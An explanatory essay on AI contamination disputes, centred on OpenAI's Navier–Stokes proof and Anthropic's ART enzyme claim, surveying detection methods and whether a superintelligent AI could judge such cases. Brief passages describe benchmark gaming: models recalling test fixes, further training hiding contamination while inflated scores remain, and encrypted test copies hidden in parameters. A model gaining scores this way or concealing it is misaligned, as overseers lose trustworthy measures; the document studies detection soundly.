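# Should a trusted superintelligent AI settle contamination disputes, and what would it mean to trust an AI as an oracle?

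## What is a contamination dispute, and why would anyone want a superintelligent judge for one?

A contamination dispute is a disagreement over whether information reached a person or system that should not have had it, whether that information shaped a result, and what should follow. In artificial intelligence, contamination means that such information has entered a model's training data (the text from which it learns) or its working context (the text in front of it while it carries out a task). Most cases are routine. For example, the answers to a test end up in the training data, and the model's score on that test no longer measures much. In September 2026, however, two disputes began over unpublished research, which is worth more than test answers. OpenAI announced a solution to a famous open problem in mathematics, and Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unusual enzyme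 system in viruses. In each case, a scientist who had used the company's products for closely related, unpublished work asked whether that work had contributed to the result.

Disputes over polluted rivers and mixed-up forensic samples have the same structure. In a river case, people may disagree about whether a solvent got into the water, whether it made anyone ill, and who should pay. The rest of this discussion covers only information, which is harder to trace than a solvent because copying it leaves the original in place.

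One way to end such a dispute would be to hand it to a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. There is no general agreement that one exists yet. It would serve as an oracle, meaning an AI that people use only to answer questions and rely on even though they can't check every answer. How far its answers bind them depends on the role they give it. An adviser offers an opinion that the parties may set aside. An arbiter is a third party whose decision ends the dispute, and a final authority is an arbiter whose decision can't be appealed. The same AI could give the same answer in any of these roles, but it is much easier to make the case for an AI adviser than for an AI final authority.

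### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Engineers and weather forecasters use them every day, but for some ninety years nobody could say whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without bound in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for a solution. The official formulation allows four kinds of answer. Versions A and B are proofs that flows stay smooth, and versions C and D are examples of blow-up in which a smooth outside force may push the fluid.

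Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, had been working together privately towards an example of this forced kind. They built on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who had developed the forcing approach. They also relied heavily on language models, chiefly Claude and OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, for most of a year, according to Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. They put their drafts into Codex throughout the collaboration. On August 15, by Buckmaster's account in Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, they obtained a blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations, a simpler version of Navier–Stokes without viscosity.

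OpenAI gave its side in a September 8 post, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). According to the post, the company began training a new internal model on August 28, and on September 1 its staff heard rumours that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. They decided to try the new model on all the open ones, using groups of agents. The agents were copies of the model that could run code, read a cached copy of the internet and message one another. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, and gave some agents easier problems, including the Euler problem. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled a version of the Euler problem that has no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, used Codex to pool the most useful ideas from each group, and switched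 to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

The group that succeeded ran about 10,000 agents at once. It found its blow-up on September 5, about 88 hours after the first launch. By then the agents had sent 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Hardly anyone disputes the result. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes several mathematicians who find the 166-page paper close to unreadable but accept it as correct because the Lean code compiles. The Clay Institute has yet to rule, and OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

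The dispute is over where the proof came from. Buckmaster had written to OpenAI on September 3, when he heard that rumours of his progress were spreading, and he spoke to the company twice by phone on September 6. He says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions or given it access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He says he asked again about training and got no answer. He also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's research in mathematics, wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge works for a competitor. When Buckmaster threatened to go public, he alleges, Bubeck asked him, "Why would you ruin your career?" Live Science reported that Bubeck has called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

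In its written reply about the data, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work until the two made it public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products (data without names or other identifying details) had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It added that the proofs differ significantly and that for Euler even the theorems differ, since only one has an outside force. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told reporters that no person or AI system had searched user data for the purpose, according to The Next Web. OpenAI firmly denied looking up the pair's data but was much less definite about training, which Buckmaster had asked about twice.

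In his first public statement, Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and that he was accusing nobody, and he called for an independent investigation. Two weeks later he told NPR that there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI knew more about the pair's work than it let on, and added that it might be the agents who knew, with no person involved.

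The circumstantial case rests mostly on the choice of method. Buckmaster says that he knows of almost nobody else who was trying to reach a blow-up through a smooth force, and that he was alarmed to hear the word "forced" from OpenAI. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reported Bubeck's claim that the company's Euler proof works by totally different means, but also that its Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. There are innocent explanations for this similarity. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach was already public, and Quanta Magazine reported that both teams relied heavily on it. Versions C and D of the official problem also mention a smooth force explicitly, so a system told to try every version would have had to consider one. Buckmaster thinks that nobody gets to this route in a few days from the problem statement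 alone, which may well be true of people but is much harder to say of ten thousand agents with a library. The shared published source accounts for the broad resemblance, and only a close comparison of the particular choices inside the two proofs could show anything more.

Whether the drafts could have entered the training data depends first on the type of account and its settings. By default OpenAI trains on content from individual ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, and it does not train on content from business accounts, according to the company help pages cited in Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme*. Live Science could not establish which kind of account Buckmaster had. The dates leave the possibility open, because the pair had their Euler result thirteen days before training of the new model began, and that training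 was still going on during the run. This is poor evidence that the drafts entered the training data, and Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, is right that nothing public proves they did. Willison makes the more basic complaint that AI companies tell customers their data may be used to improve model performance but never explain what this means.

### The mathematics advisory group

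The dispute soon drew in mathematicians who had no stake in the proof. On September 11, NPR reported, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known award in mathematics, published a statement about the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and their own community. OpenAI approached several mathematicians about joining an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they set up their own body instead. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) launched on September 21 with nine members, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It is the closest thing to a standing human panel for disputes of this kind, but it can do little about them.

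AGMAI says in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it advises AI companies on their dealings with mathematicians, including how they present and release results. It says that its members are unpaid, that it publishes its recommendations, and that it cannot make decisions for any company. Hairer (2026), one of the nine members, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that nobody else takes part in their conversations and that they have signed nothing to limit what they say in public, apart from "obvious confidentiality requirements". OpenAI has also said publicly that the group would not advise on how fast the company pushes ahead with mathematics internally.

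What OpenAI expects of the group differs somewhat from what the group has taken on. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, reported that the company wants the group to review emerging results and help assess their significance. But according to the Russian news report *Ведущие математики создали независимую группу для работы с ИИ-компаниями* (2026), the group expressly did not confirm in its launch announcement how many results OpenAI had, whether they were correct or where they came from. Buckmaster wants somebody to find out the last of these.

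AGMAI released its recommendations on September 29. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians and opens by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the group asked companies that continue anyway to publish their results quickly and disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each one. A week later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results, and wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the group's recommendations.

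It had not followed all of them. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* noted that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems. Withholding the prompts is a serious omission for a contamination dispute, because they would show what people had told the model before it began. Engadget also said the advisory group had confirmed the breakthroughs, but this appears to be wrong. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed the findings, which fits everything the group has written about its own role. AGMAI only advises OpenAI, which is free to reject its advice. Nobody has asked AGMAI to rule on whether Buckmaster's drafts helped to produce a proof, or given it the records it would need to do so.

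### The enzyme dispute

On September 23, Anthropic said that Claude had found a new system built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Its biologists had given the model five known examples and asked it to look for interesting new ones in large databases of genetic sequences, mostly from microbes and viruses. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that they went through more than 200,000 of the enzymes. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that they picked out 3,500 and narrowed these to the 20 most compelling.

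One agent then reported a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase in jumbo phages, a kind of virus that infects bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the microbial system behind today's gene-editing tools, and Anthropic named the find array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. Nobody has yet shown what the system does, and Anthropic acknowledged that the enzyme itself was not new. Dasgupta reports in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the array of repeats and an additional protein of unknown function.

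Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied within days that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems, which they called jumbotrons, for four years and had recognised the array more than a year earlier. He had not published, but he had discussed the jumbotrons with Claude a great deal. According to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, an Irish Times article carrying reporting by The New York Times, he gave Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the jumbotrons, and the group uploaded further details while doing administrative chores. The New York Times reviewed Slack messages, figures and records of the conversations, which seem to confirm that Claude was deeply involved in his research.

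Mestre's suspicion rests on more than the shared subject. Jumbotrons are rare, and their RNA genes are hard to tell apart from random sequence, so he doubts that agents could have found them so quickly unaided. He also points to an overlap in the data. Anthropic said that its AI had independently retrieved raw data from a 2022 experiment on a microbe infected with jumbo phages and had used it to show that the RNA molecules occur at high levels. Mestre's group had analysed the same data a year before, for a similar purpose, and had shared the unpublished analysis with Claude. Still, he told the newspaper that "coincidences happen", and he thinks it impossible to be sure without a closer look at what the AI did. Anthropic has not published the precise prompts.

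Anthropic's answer was broader than OpenAI's and unhedged. The company said that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. If this is accurate, Mestre's conversations cannot have reached the model through training, and the resemblance needs another explanation. One possibility is that some of the knowledge was already circulating openly. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field know about these systems. Another possible source is a patent covering the enzymes, filed in 2023 by a company for which Mestre once consulted, though it may not describe the repeats. The 2022 data were also available to anyone looking for RNA from infected microbes.

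### Access, influence and consequence

Both disputes involve three separate questions: whether the material reached the system (access), whether the result would have been different without it (influence), and what should follow from the answers (consequence). Much of the bad feeling has come from people answering one of these questions when they were asked another.

An AI model can gain access to someone's work in several ways. It may look something up while it works, its makers may have trained it on the material months earlier, or a person who has heard something may drop a hint in a prompt. A third dispute, smaller than the other two, shows what happens when these kinds of access are confused. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) describes the case of Andreas Thom, a mathematician in Dresden who had spent months working through a problem in ChatGPT. In August OpenAI announced that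 Astra had constructed the first non-sofic group, an infinite algebraic object that finite permutations cannot approximate, and Thom saw that Astra had taken the same unfashionable route as he had. He asked two OpenAI researchers whether his chats had entered the training data and whether the system could reach them while it worked on the proof. The reply, as he quotes it, was a single line to the effect that this had not happened. In September, after reading the admission about de-identified data in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes statement, Thom concluded that the reply had covered only direct access, and he calls it dishonest in hindsight. OpenAI had not responded publicly when Notebookcheck reported the story. Thom, like Buckmaster and Mestre, does not claim to have proof.

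Influence is harder to establish than access, because it depends on what the same run would have produced if the model had had no exposure to the material. Access is necessary for influence but doesn't prove it. A draft among trillions of words of training data may have no effect on a particular proof, or it may make the model favour one approach out of twenty. Influence also varies in degree and kind, since the material may have supplied the decisive idea, saved a week of work, or only made an unpromising approach seem worth another try.

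Nobody denies that rumours influenced OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says the rumours of September 1 inspired its effort, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company was curious whether its own model could do it too. Without the rumours of Buckmaster and Alpöge's progress, OpenAI would probably not have made its run that week. It is still unclear whether their mathematics shaped the proof. The rumours themselves count as contamination only if OpenAI should not have had the news that a problem had been solved. Scholarship has never had a rule against having such news, and mathematicians have always gossiped. But Willison points out that in computer security, a rumour of an unpatched flaw can now be enough for somebody's agents to find it, and he wonders whether mathematics has become like that. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles,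 fears that researchers will stop sharing promising directions altogether.

The question of consequence is different because no log file contains the answer. Suppose Buckmaster's account was a personal one with the default setting in place, and OpenAI did train on his drafts. The company would have had permission of a sort. Whether a default that a customer never changed amounts to consent to compete with him is a question about fairness and contracts. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) frames the issue in much the same way, asking who owns work that people complete with AI tools and whether the labs are competing with their own customers. The definition of contamination raises the same difficulty, because it refers to information that should have stayed out, and somebody has to decide what that includes.

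Some remedies are also much larger than others. OpenAI has acknowledged the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem, which was a small concession. Co-authorship, money, or a change in how companies treat the drafts of people who work on open problems would be a larger one. In the enzyme case, the remedy might be as small as a correction. Anthropic had claimed that its AI took "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own", and if Mestre's work did guide the search, Anthropic would have to remove "on its own".

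### The appeal of an AI judge

In all of these disputes, one side holds nearly all the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have the training data, the prompts, the agents' messages and the records of who looked at what. Buckmaster, Mestre and Thom have their own drafts and a sense that the resemblance is too close. Thom switched off training on his chats on June 29, but he can't check whether the setting worked, and it doesn't affect his earlier conversations. The most he can do is ask OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial. When the company that holds the records also reports what is in them, outsiders can't tell a true denial from a false one, so even an honest company can't clear its name.

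The obvious remedy is to open the records, but the companies have reason to hesitate. Training data that include one mathematician's drafts also include other people's, along with much else that customers typed believing nobody would read it. Few people are qualified to judge the records, and they are seldom neutral. Someone who can tell whether a step in a blow-up proof is routine or a sign of contamination is likely to be working on blow-up, and may be a friend or rival of the parties. Alpöge, who would know better than almost anyone what to look for, works for OpenAI's closest competitor. A human inspector also can't erase the memory of a stranger's unpublished theorem or a company's training methods. An AI could in principle read the records inside the company, give a verdict with a few reasons, and then be deleted along with its memory of what it read.

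There is also too much material for people to read. The agents alone produced 130 billion tokens on the way to the Navier–Stokes proof. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person reading 2,000 hours a year would need more than 3,000 years to get through them. A thousand readers would need more than three years, and none of them would have seen enough to notice that an idea in one agent's message resembled a remark in a draft from July. The training data are far larger still. The disputes will also become more common. OpenAI put roughly 4,000 problems to the model behind its October release, according to International Business Times Australia, and for any of the hundreds of results, there could be someone like Thom or Buckmaster who had been working on the same thing in a chat window.

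Mathematicians have also recently seen a machine settle most of a dispute quickly. Referees might have spent years deciding whether the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, but Lean removed most of the doubt within days, before many people had understood the argument. It is natural to want a machine to settle the proof's origin as well, although the two problems are less alike than they seem. Lean checks each step against fixed rules that everyone can inspect, which takes no special intelligence. There are no agreed rules for deciding where an idea came from, so a judge of origins would have to use judgement, and people would have to take much of that judgement on trust.

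The proposal assumes that the records contain an answer and that a sufficiently intelligent reader could find it using the available methods of detecting contamination. It also assumes that the judge would report what it found, even when a different answer would please the people who run it or spare them embarrassment, and that those people could not pressure it. That is a lot to assume when the firms best placed to build such a judge include the accused. Finally, it assumes that the losing side would accept the ruling. Thom already has a one-line answer from people who were in a position to know, and he does not believe it, so a one-line answer from a machine would have to be more convincing.

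## Which parts of a contamination dispute could greater intelligence settle?

Researchers developed most methods of detecting contamination to find out whether a model has seen the answers to a test, which is a simpler problem than Buckmaster's. The investigator of a test knows exactly which text to look for, and the training data may contain many copies of it. An unpublished draft may have gone in once, or in altered form. Any judge of a research dispute would still have to start from these methods, and greater intelligence would improve some of them a great deal and others hardly at all.

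### Searching the training data

The obvious method is to search the training data for the disputed text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search engine for internet-sized text collections, follows the usual procedure. The program takes 50-character stretches of a test question, starting a new one at each word, and calculates what share of them appear somewhere in the collection. A question counts as clean if the share is under 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between. The developers of a family of open models used a similar scan, based on runs of eight tokens, and report in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that contamination was rare in all their data. They also say the scan will not find paraphrased or translated test items.

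That exception is very large. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026) studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that, in different words, pose the same task as a test item or supply the insight needed to solve it. They converted about 260 gigabytes of text into embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together) and had a language model judge the closest matches. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of their problems from the competition site CodeForces. They then ran these duplicates through filters that several AI developers have published. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the filters removed about 11% of the CodeForces duplicates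 and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

A mathematical idea survives rewording at least as well as a programming exercise does. If a company's pipeline had turned a draft into practice problems, a search for the draft's sentences could find nothing even though the idea was still in the data. A more intelligent judge would clearly be better at finding the idea, because that requires understanding the mathematics. The language model that Spiesberger and colleagues used as a judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one task was part of the other, though it seldom flagged unrelated pairs.

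### Testing the model from outside

People who can't see the training data have to test the finished model. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found an elegant way to do this for test sets. The questions in a published test come in some order, usually an arbitrary one. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer that order to any other, whereas a model that has memorised part of the file will find the published order more probable. The investigator therefore asks the model for the probability of the questions in their published order, and then for their probability in each of *m* random shuffles. If *b* of the shuffles score higher than the published order, then

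p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

Suppose the published order scores above all of 999 shuffles. Then b = 0, m = 999, and p = 1/1000 = 0.001. A model that had never seen the file would score the published order highest in about one in a thousand such tests. The probability that the model is clean also depends on how plausible contamination was beforehand, so it need not be 0.1%.

Oren and colleagues trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on data in which they had planted ten test sets, some once and some up to a hundred times. A faster variant of their test detected every set that appeared ten or more times and none of the three that appeared once. In further trials, detection became reliable at around four copies. The test also works only on verbatim copies, and only if the items have no natural order. The steps of a draft proof have a natural order because each depends on those before it. Any competent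 model will assign a higher probability to the original than to a shuffled version, whether or not it has seen the draft, so the ordering test is useless to Buckmaster.

Membership inference is more general. The investigator measures how well the model predicts a text and compares this with how well it would be expected to if it had never trained on that text. In the strongest versions, the investigator trains many "reference models", some with the text and some without, to see how the results differ. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 of them, with up to a billion parameters each. They scored the method by the chance that it ranks a text from the training data above one from outside, so guessing gives 0.5. Under ordinary training conditions, the score stayed below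 0.7, and doubling the reference models from 128 to 256 improved it by only 0.2%. Repetition mattered more, as training a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the score from 0.62 to 0.74. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports stronger signals for documents from the later, post-training stages, possibly because developers train on these documents more often. A draft added at that stage might be easier to detect than Hayes and colleagues' results suggest.

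Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On* that membership inference cannot serve as proof. To convince a third party, the accuser has to show that the method has a low false-positive rate, which is the probability that it would accuse a developer who had not used the text. The accuser can't estimate this rate because doing so requires models trained without the text. The accuser has only one model, does not know what else is in its training data, and can't afford to retrain it without the text.

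Researchers have tried several substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues argue that none is sound in general. One is to measure how often the method wrongly flags texts written after the developer stopped collecting data. But newer texts mention newer events, and a model may assign them lower probability for that reason alone. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but using them limits the test to a narrow window of dates, and developers' stated cutoffs aren't always accurate. Another substitute is to compare the published text with versions the author might have published instead. But publication changes the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and a developer had removed every passage of her books from its data. The model would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because it had been trained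 on the reviews and fan pages.

In the Navier–Stokes dispute, a model could have learned Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach from their published papers. Such a model would probably predict the text of their draft well even if none of the draft was in its training data. Zhang and colleagues extend their argument to "future, better" attacks, because greater sensitivity would not help establish the error rate. I think the argument succeeds against anyone who has only the finished model, but it is weaker against a judge inside the company with enough computing power to retrain it. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) claims to solve part of the problem by controlling the rate of false identifications across a whole set of documents. Such methods still need a suitable comparison group of documents known to be outside the training data, and the parties often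 disagree about which documents those are.

Authors can avoid the problem if they plan ahead. Zhang and colleagues recommend that an author pick a random string from a large set and hide it in the document before releasing it. The investigator later ranks every string in the set by how likely the model finds it. If there are N strings and the model has had no contact with the hidden one, the chance that it ranks in the top k is at most k/N. This test requires no retraining. An author can also watermark the text by spreading a faint statistical pattern through the wording. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports that one such scheme detected 73.4% of the models trained on marked text while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. That result came from a seven-billion-parameter model with marked text injected at a rate of 10%, a far larger share than one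 mathematician's drafts would make up. Both methods require the author to plant the mark before the model trains, and none of Buckmaster, Mestre and Thom has said that he did.

Even a sound test can produce false accusations if enough people use it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes tests that look reliable for one claimant but produce false claims when many owners test the same model. With a 1% false-positive rate, a thousand researchers who each tested a clean model would make about ten false accusations in good faith.

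### Measuring influence

An influence function estimates how much more or less likely a particular output would have become if the developer had given one training document slightly less weight. The calculation combines the direction in which the document pushed the model's parameters, the direction that would make the output more likely, and a correction for how the parameters interact. For a large model, the correction is too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it. The estimate is most accurate for small changes near the finished model, but a dispute concerns a whole document and everything that followed from it. The calculation also requires access to the model's parameters and the document.

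The alternative is to train the model again without the disputed data and see what changes. Spiesberger and colleagues did this on a small scale. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 clean examples, and again with 500 of those examples replaced by reworded versions of half the problems in a reasoning test. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than the clean ones on the *other* half of the test, which they had not seen in any form. In one of the three models, part of the gap came from the clean version getting worse. Still, this is the right kind of evidence for influence, and it reveals an influence that no search for copied answers would have found.

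This would be much harder to do for the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI would have to retrain a frontier model and then repeat an 88-hour run by 10,000 agents several times, with and without the drafts, because any single run could succeed or fail by luck. Somebody would also have to decide whether "without the drafts" means removing only the files or also any training exercises that the company derived from them. If the retrained model found a similar proof in four runs out of five, OpenAI could reasonably say that it had not needed Buckmaster's work. He could reply that the drafts might still have helped on September 5.

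### The SWE-bench Verified audit

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, illustrates what investigators can do at present. The test consists of 500 real software problems from public projects, each with a human-written fix and a set of tests that a correct solution should pass. Developers had used it since 2024 to compare their models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) gave two reasons to stop, which reports of the audit often treat as one.

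One reason was that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Most often, the tests required an implementation detail that the problem statement never mentioned, such as a particular function name. The 59.4% is therefore a rate of faulty tests among hard problems, not a rate of contamination.

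The other reason was contamination. To investigate it, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the official fix and the tests for every problem and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns to see what they could recall. A judge model rated how much new, specific information they revealed. Where the evidence looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away in its questions. All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. Gemini did this for one problem when given little more than the problem's identification number.

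There was some evidence of influence too. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem statement did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that a later release of the software had introduced it. Investigators rarely get such clear evidence that a model used outside knowledge. A judge might find something similar in the Navier–Stokes agents' messages, though models seldom identify the source of an idea they picked up in training.

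Outsiders could check part of this, because the problems are public, OpenAI printed an example for each model, and anyone with access to the same models could try the questions again. They can't check how widespread the contamination is, because OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks are affected or report any search of its own training data, and only Anthropic and Google could search theirs. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, now labels the test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. In February OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but it later audited that test too and now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

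### Four obstacles

Four things can keep a judge from settling a contamination dispute: lack of skill, lack of access, lost evidence, and disagreement over rules or values. Greater intelligence would remove only the lack of skill.

Greater intelligence could help where the evidence exists but nobody has the skill to interpret it. Much of the Navier–Stokes dispute is like this. A superintelligence could read all the agents' messages and compare the proof with the pair's drafts in detail. It could recognise an idea after several rewordings, and could probably invent better statistical tests. It might also be able to estimate accurately how often a large group of agents would find the forced approach unaided, which mathematicians can only guess at.

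Access depends on who holds the records and who can compel their release. Spiesberger and colleagues found that at least 49.5% of the questions in a logic test appeared word for word in Olmo 3's training data, which its developers had missed and then corrected. Finding this took no exceptional intelligence, but it did require data that outsiders could open. Similarly, *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) notes that a 2025 ruling on Anthropic's use of books relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model.

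Parties that hold the records can also influence what evidence a court sees. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a case in which Workday, a maker of hiring software, offered the plaintiffs training data. The offer apparently covered the training data for one component but not the records of how the system had scored real applicants. A superintelligent judge would recognize that this was the wrong data and know what to request instead, but it would still need someone with the power to compel Workday to provide it.

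Evidence can also disappear. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve all ChatGPT output logs, including those that users had deleted, because publishers and authors wanted them as evidence. Such an order protects only what still exists. Removing names from customers' data protects privacy but may destroy the link a judge would need to trace a passage back to Buckmaster. Traces inside a model can also fade. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that further training can hide the signs of contamination while much of the unearned gain in test scores remains. A clever judge can sometimes reconstruct a lost record from backups, invoices or emails, if those survive.

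The remaining disagreements are about rules or values, and people can have them while agreeing on every fact. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts training on exact copies or paraphrases of test questions as contamination, but also training on different questions from the same source, which human students do when they revise. Commenters on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a forum post about the International Mathematical Olympiad, disagreed about this kind of training without disputing what the training data would contain. One gave odds for an AI "NOT trained on prior IMO/maths contest questions". Others answered that human contestants work through hundreds of old problems, and one called the condition ridiculous.

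Credit and payment raise the same difficulty. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) observes that input records, attribution methods and audits of a model's output do not by themselves determine who should receive credit or money. If questions of fairness have objectively correct answers, a superintelligence might find those too. But if it concluded that training on a customer's drafts by default is unfair, OpenAI could fairly object that nobody had told it of this rule in August. A judge can help by working out what each possible rule would reward and whom it would hurt, but people would still have to choose one.

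### How far can a judge get on faint traces?

A superintelligence might infer much more than we can from the phrasing of a lemma, the order in which agents tried ideas, or slight irregularities in a model's parameters. Membership inference has performed poorly, but those results are for particular methods, and nobody has shown that these methods come close to the limit of what a model's behaviour reveals. A superintelligence might even predict what a retrained model would do without the expense of retraining it, which would answer much of Zhang and colleagues' objection. People could test such predictions on smaller models that they can afford to retrain.

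But the reply assumes the model contains readable traces. If the model would have turned out the same whether it learned an idea from the pair's draft or from a public paper, then no reader, however intelligent, could tell from the model which one it learned from. A trace can also exist but be unreadable. Oren and colleagues give the example of a developer who hides an encrypted copy of a test in a model's parameters, where even someone who could inspect every parameter would find it nearly impossible to detect. In cases like these, an honest superintelligence could offer at most a probability.

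Suppose the judge begins with a 20% chance that a researcher's draft influenced a company's result, which is odds of 1 to 4. It then finds a similarity between the two that is three times as likely if there was influence as if there was not. The odds become 3 to 4, or 43%. Next it searches the company's records for the draft and finds nothing. If the search would have found the draft 90% of the time, and never raises a false alarm, then finding nothing is a tenth as likely with influence as without it. The odds fall to 0.3 to 4, or 7%. If the search would have found the draft only half the time, the odds fall to 1.5 to 4, or 27%.

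"We searched and found nothing" means little unless we know how good the search was. If a text search caught only 11% of reworded material, as the combined filters did with the CodeForces duplicates, a clean result would lower the judge's estimate only from 43% to 40%. By contrast, a positive result from the watermark test above would raise a 20% suspicion of access to 95%, because that result is about 73 times more likely for a model trained on the marked text than for a clean one.

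Greater intelligence could improve several of these numbers. A better reader might turn the 50% search into a 90% one, or show that the published papers made the similarity likely anyway, which would bring the factor of three closer to one. It can't search files that the company has withheld or deleted. People could also disagree about the starting figure. After the same similarity and the better search, someone who distrusted the company and started at 50% would end at 23%, while someone who started at 5% would end below 2%. And no calculation determines whether 7%, or 27%, is enough to require a correction, an apology or a share of the credit.

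### Preventing disputes

Preventing contamination is usually easier than detecting it, because the evidence needed to detect it may be missing. For tests of AI models, prevention means using new questions. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, propose that researchers treat a test as leaked once anyone puts it online or sends it to a model over a network. They would replace fixed tests with a steady supply of live competitions, in which independent teams attempt a new task at the same time and before a deadline. They accept that this makes results harder to reproduce, because nobody can reuse the questions. All of them worked at Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, so they have an interest in the proposal.

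They admit, however, that competitions often leak. In one, contestants had to find artificial alien signals hidden in radio telescope data, and the files' timestamps revealed which ones contained them. In another, on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data and included a graph of it. The organisers were careful, but the leaks came from details that nobody had thought of as information. A superintelligent reviewer could be very useful for finding such leaks before a competition opened, when the organisers could still fix them.

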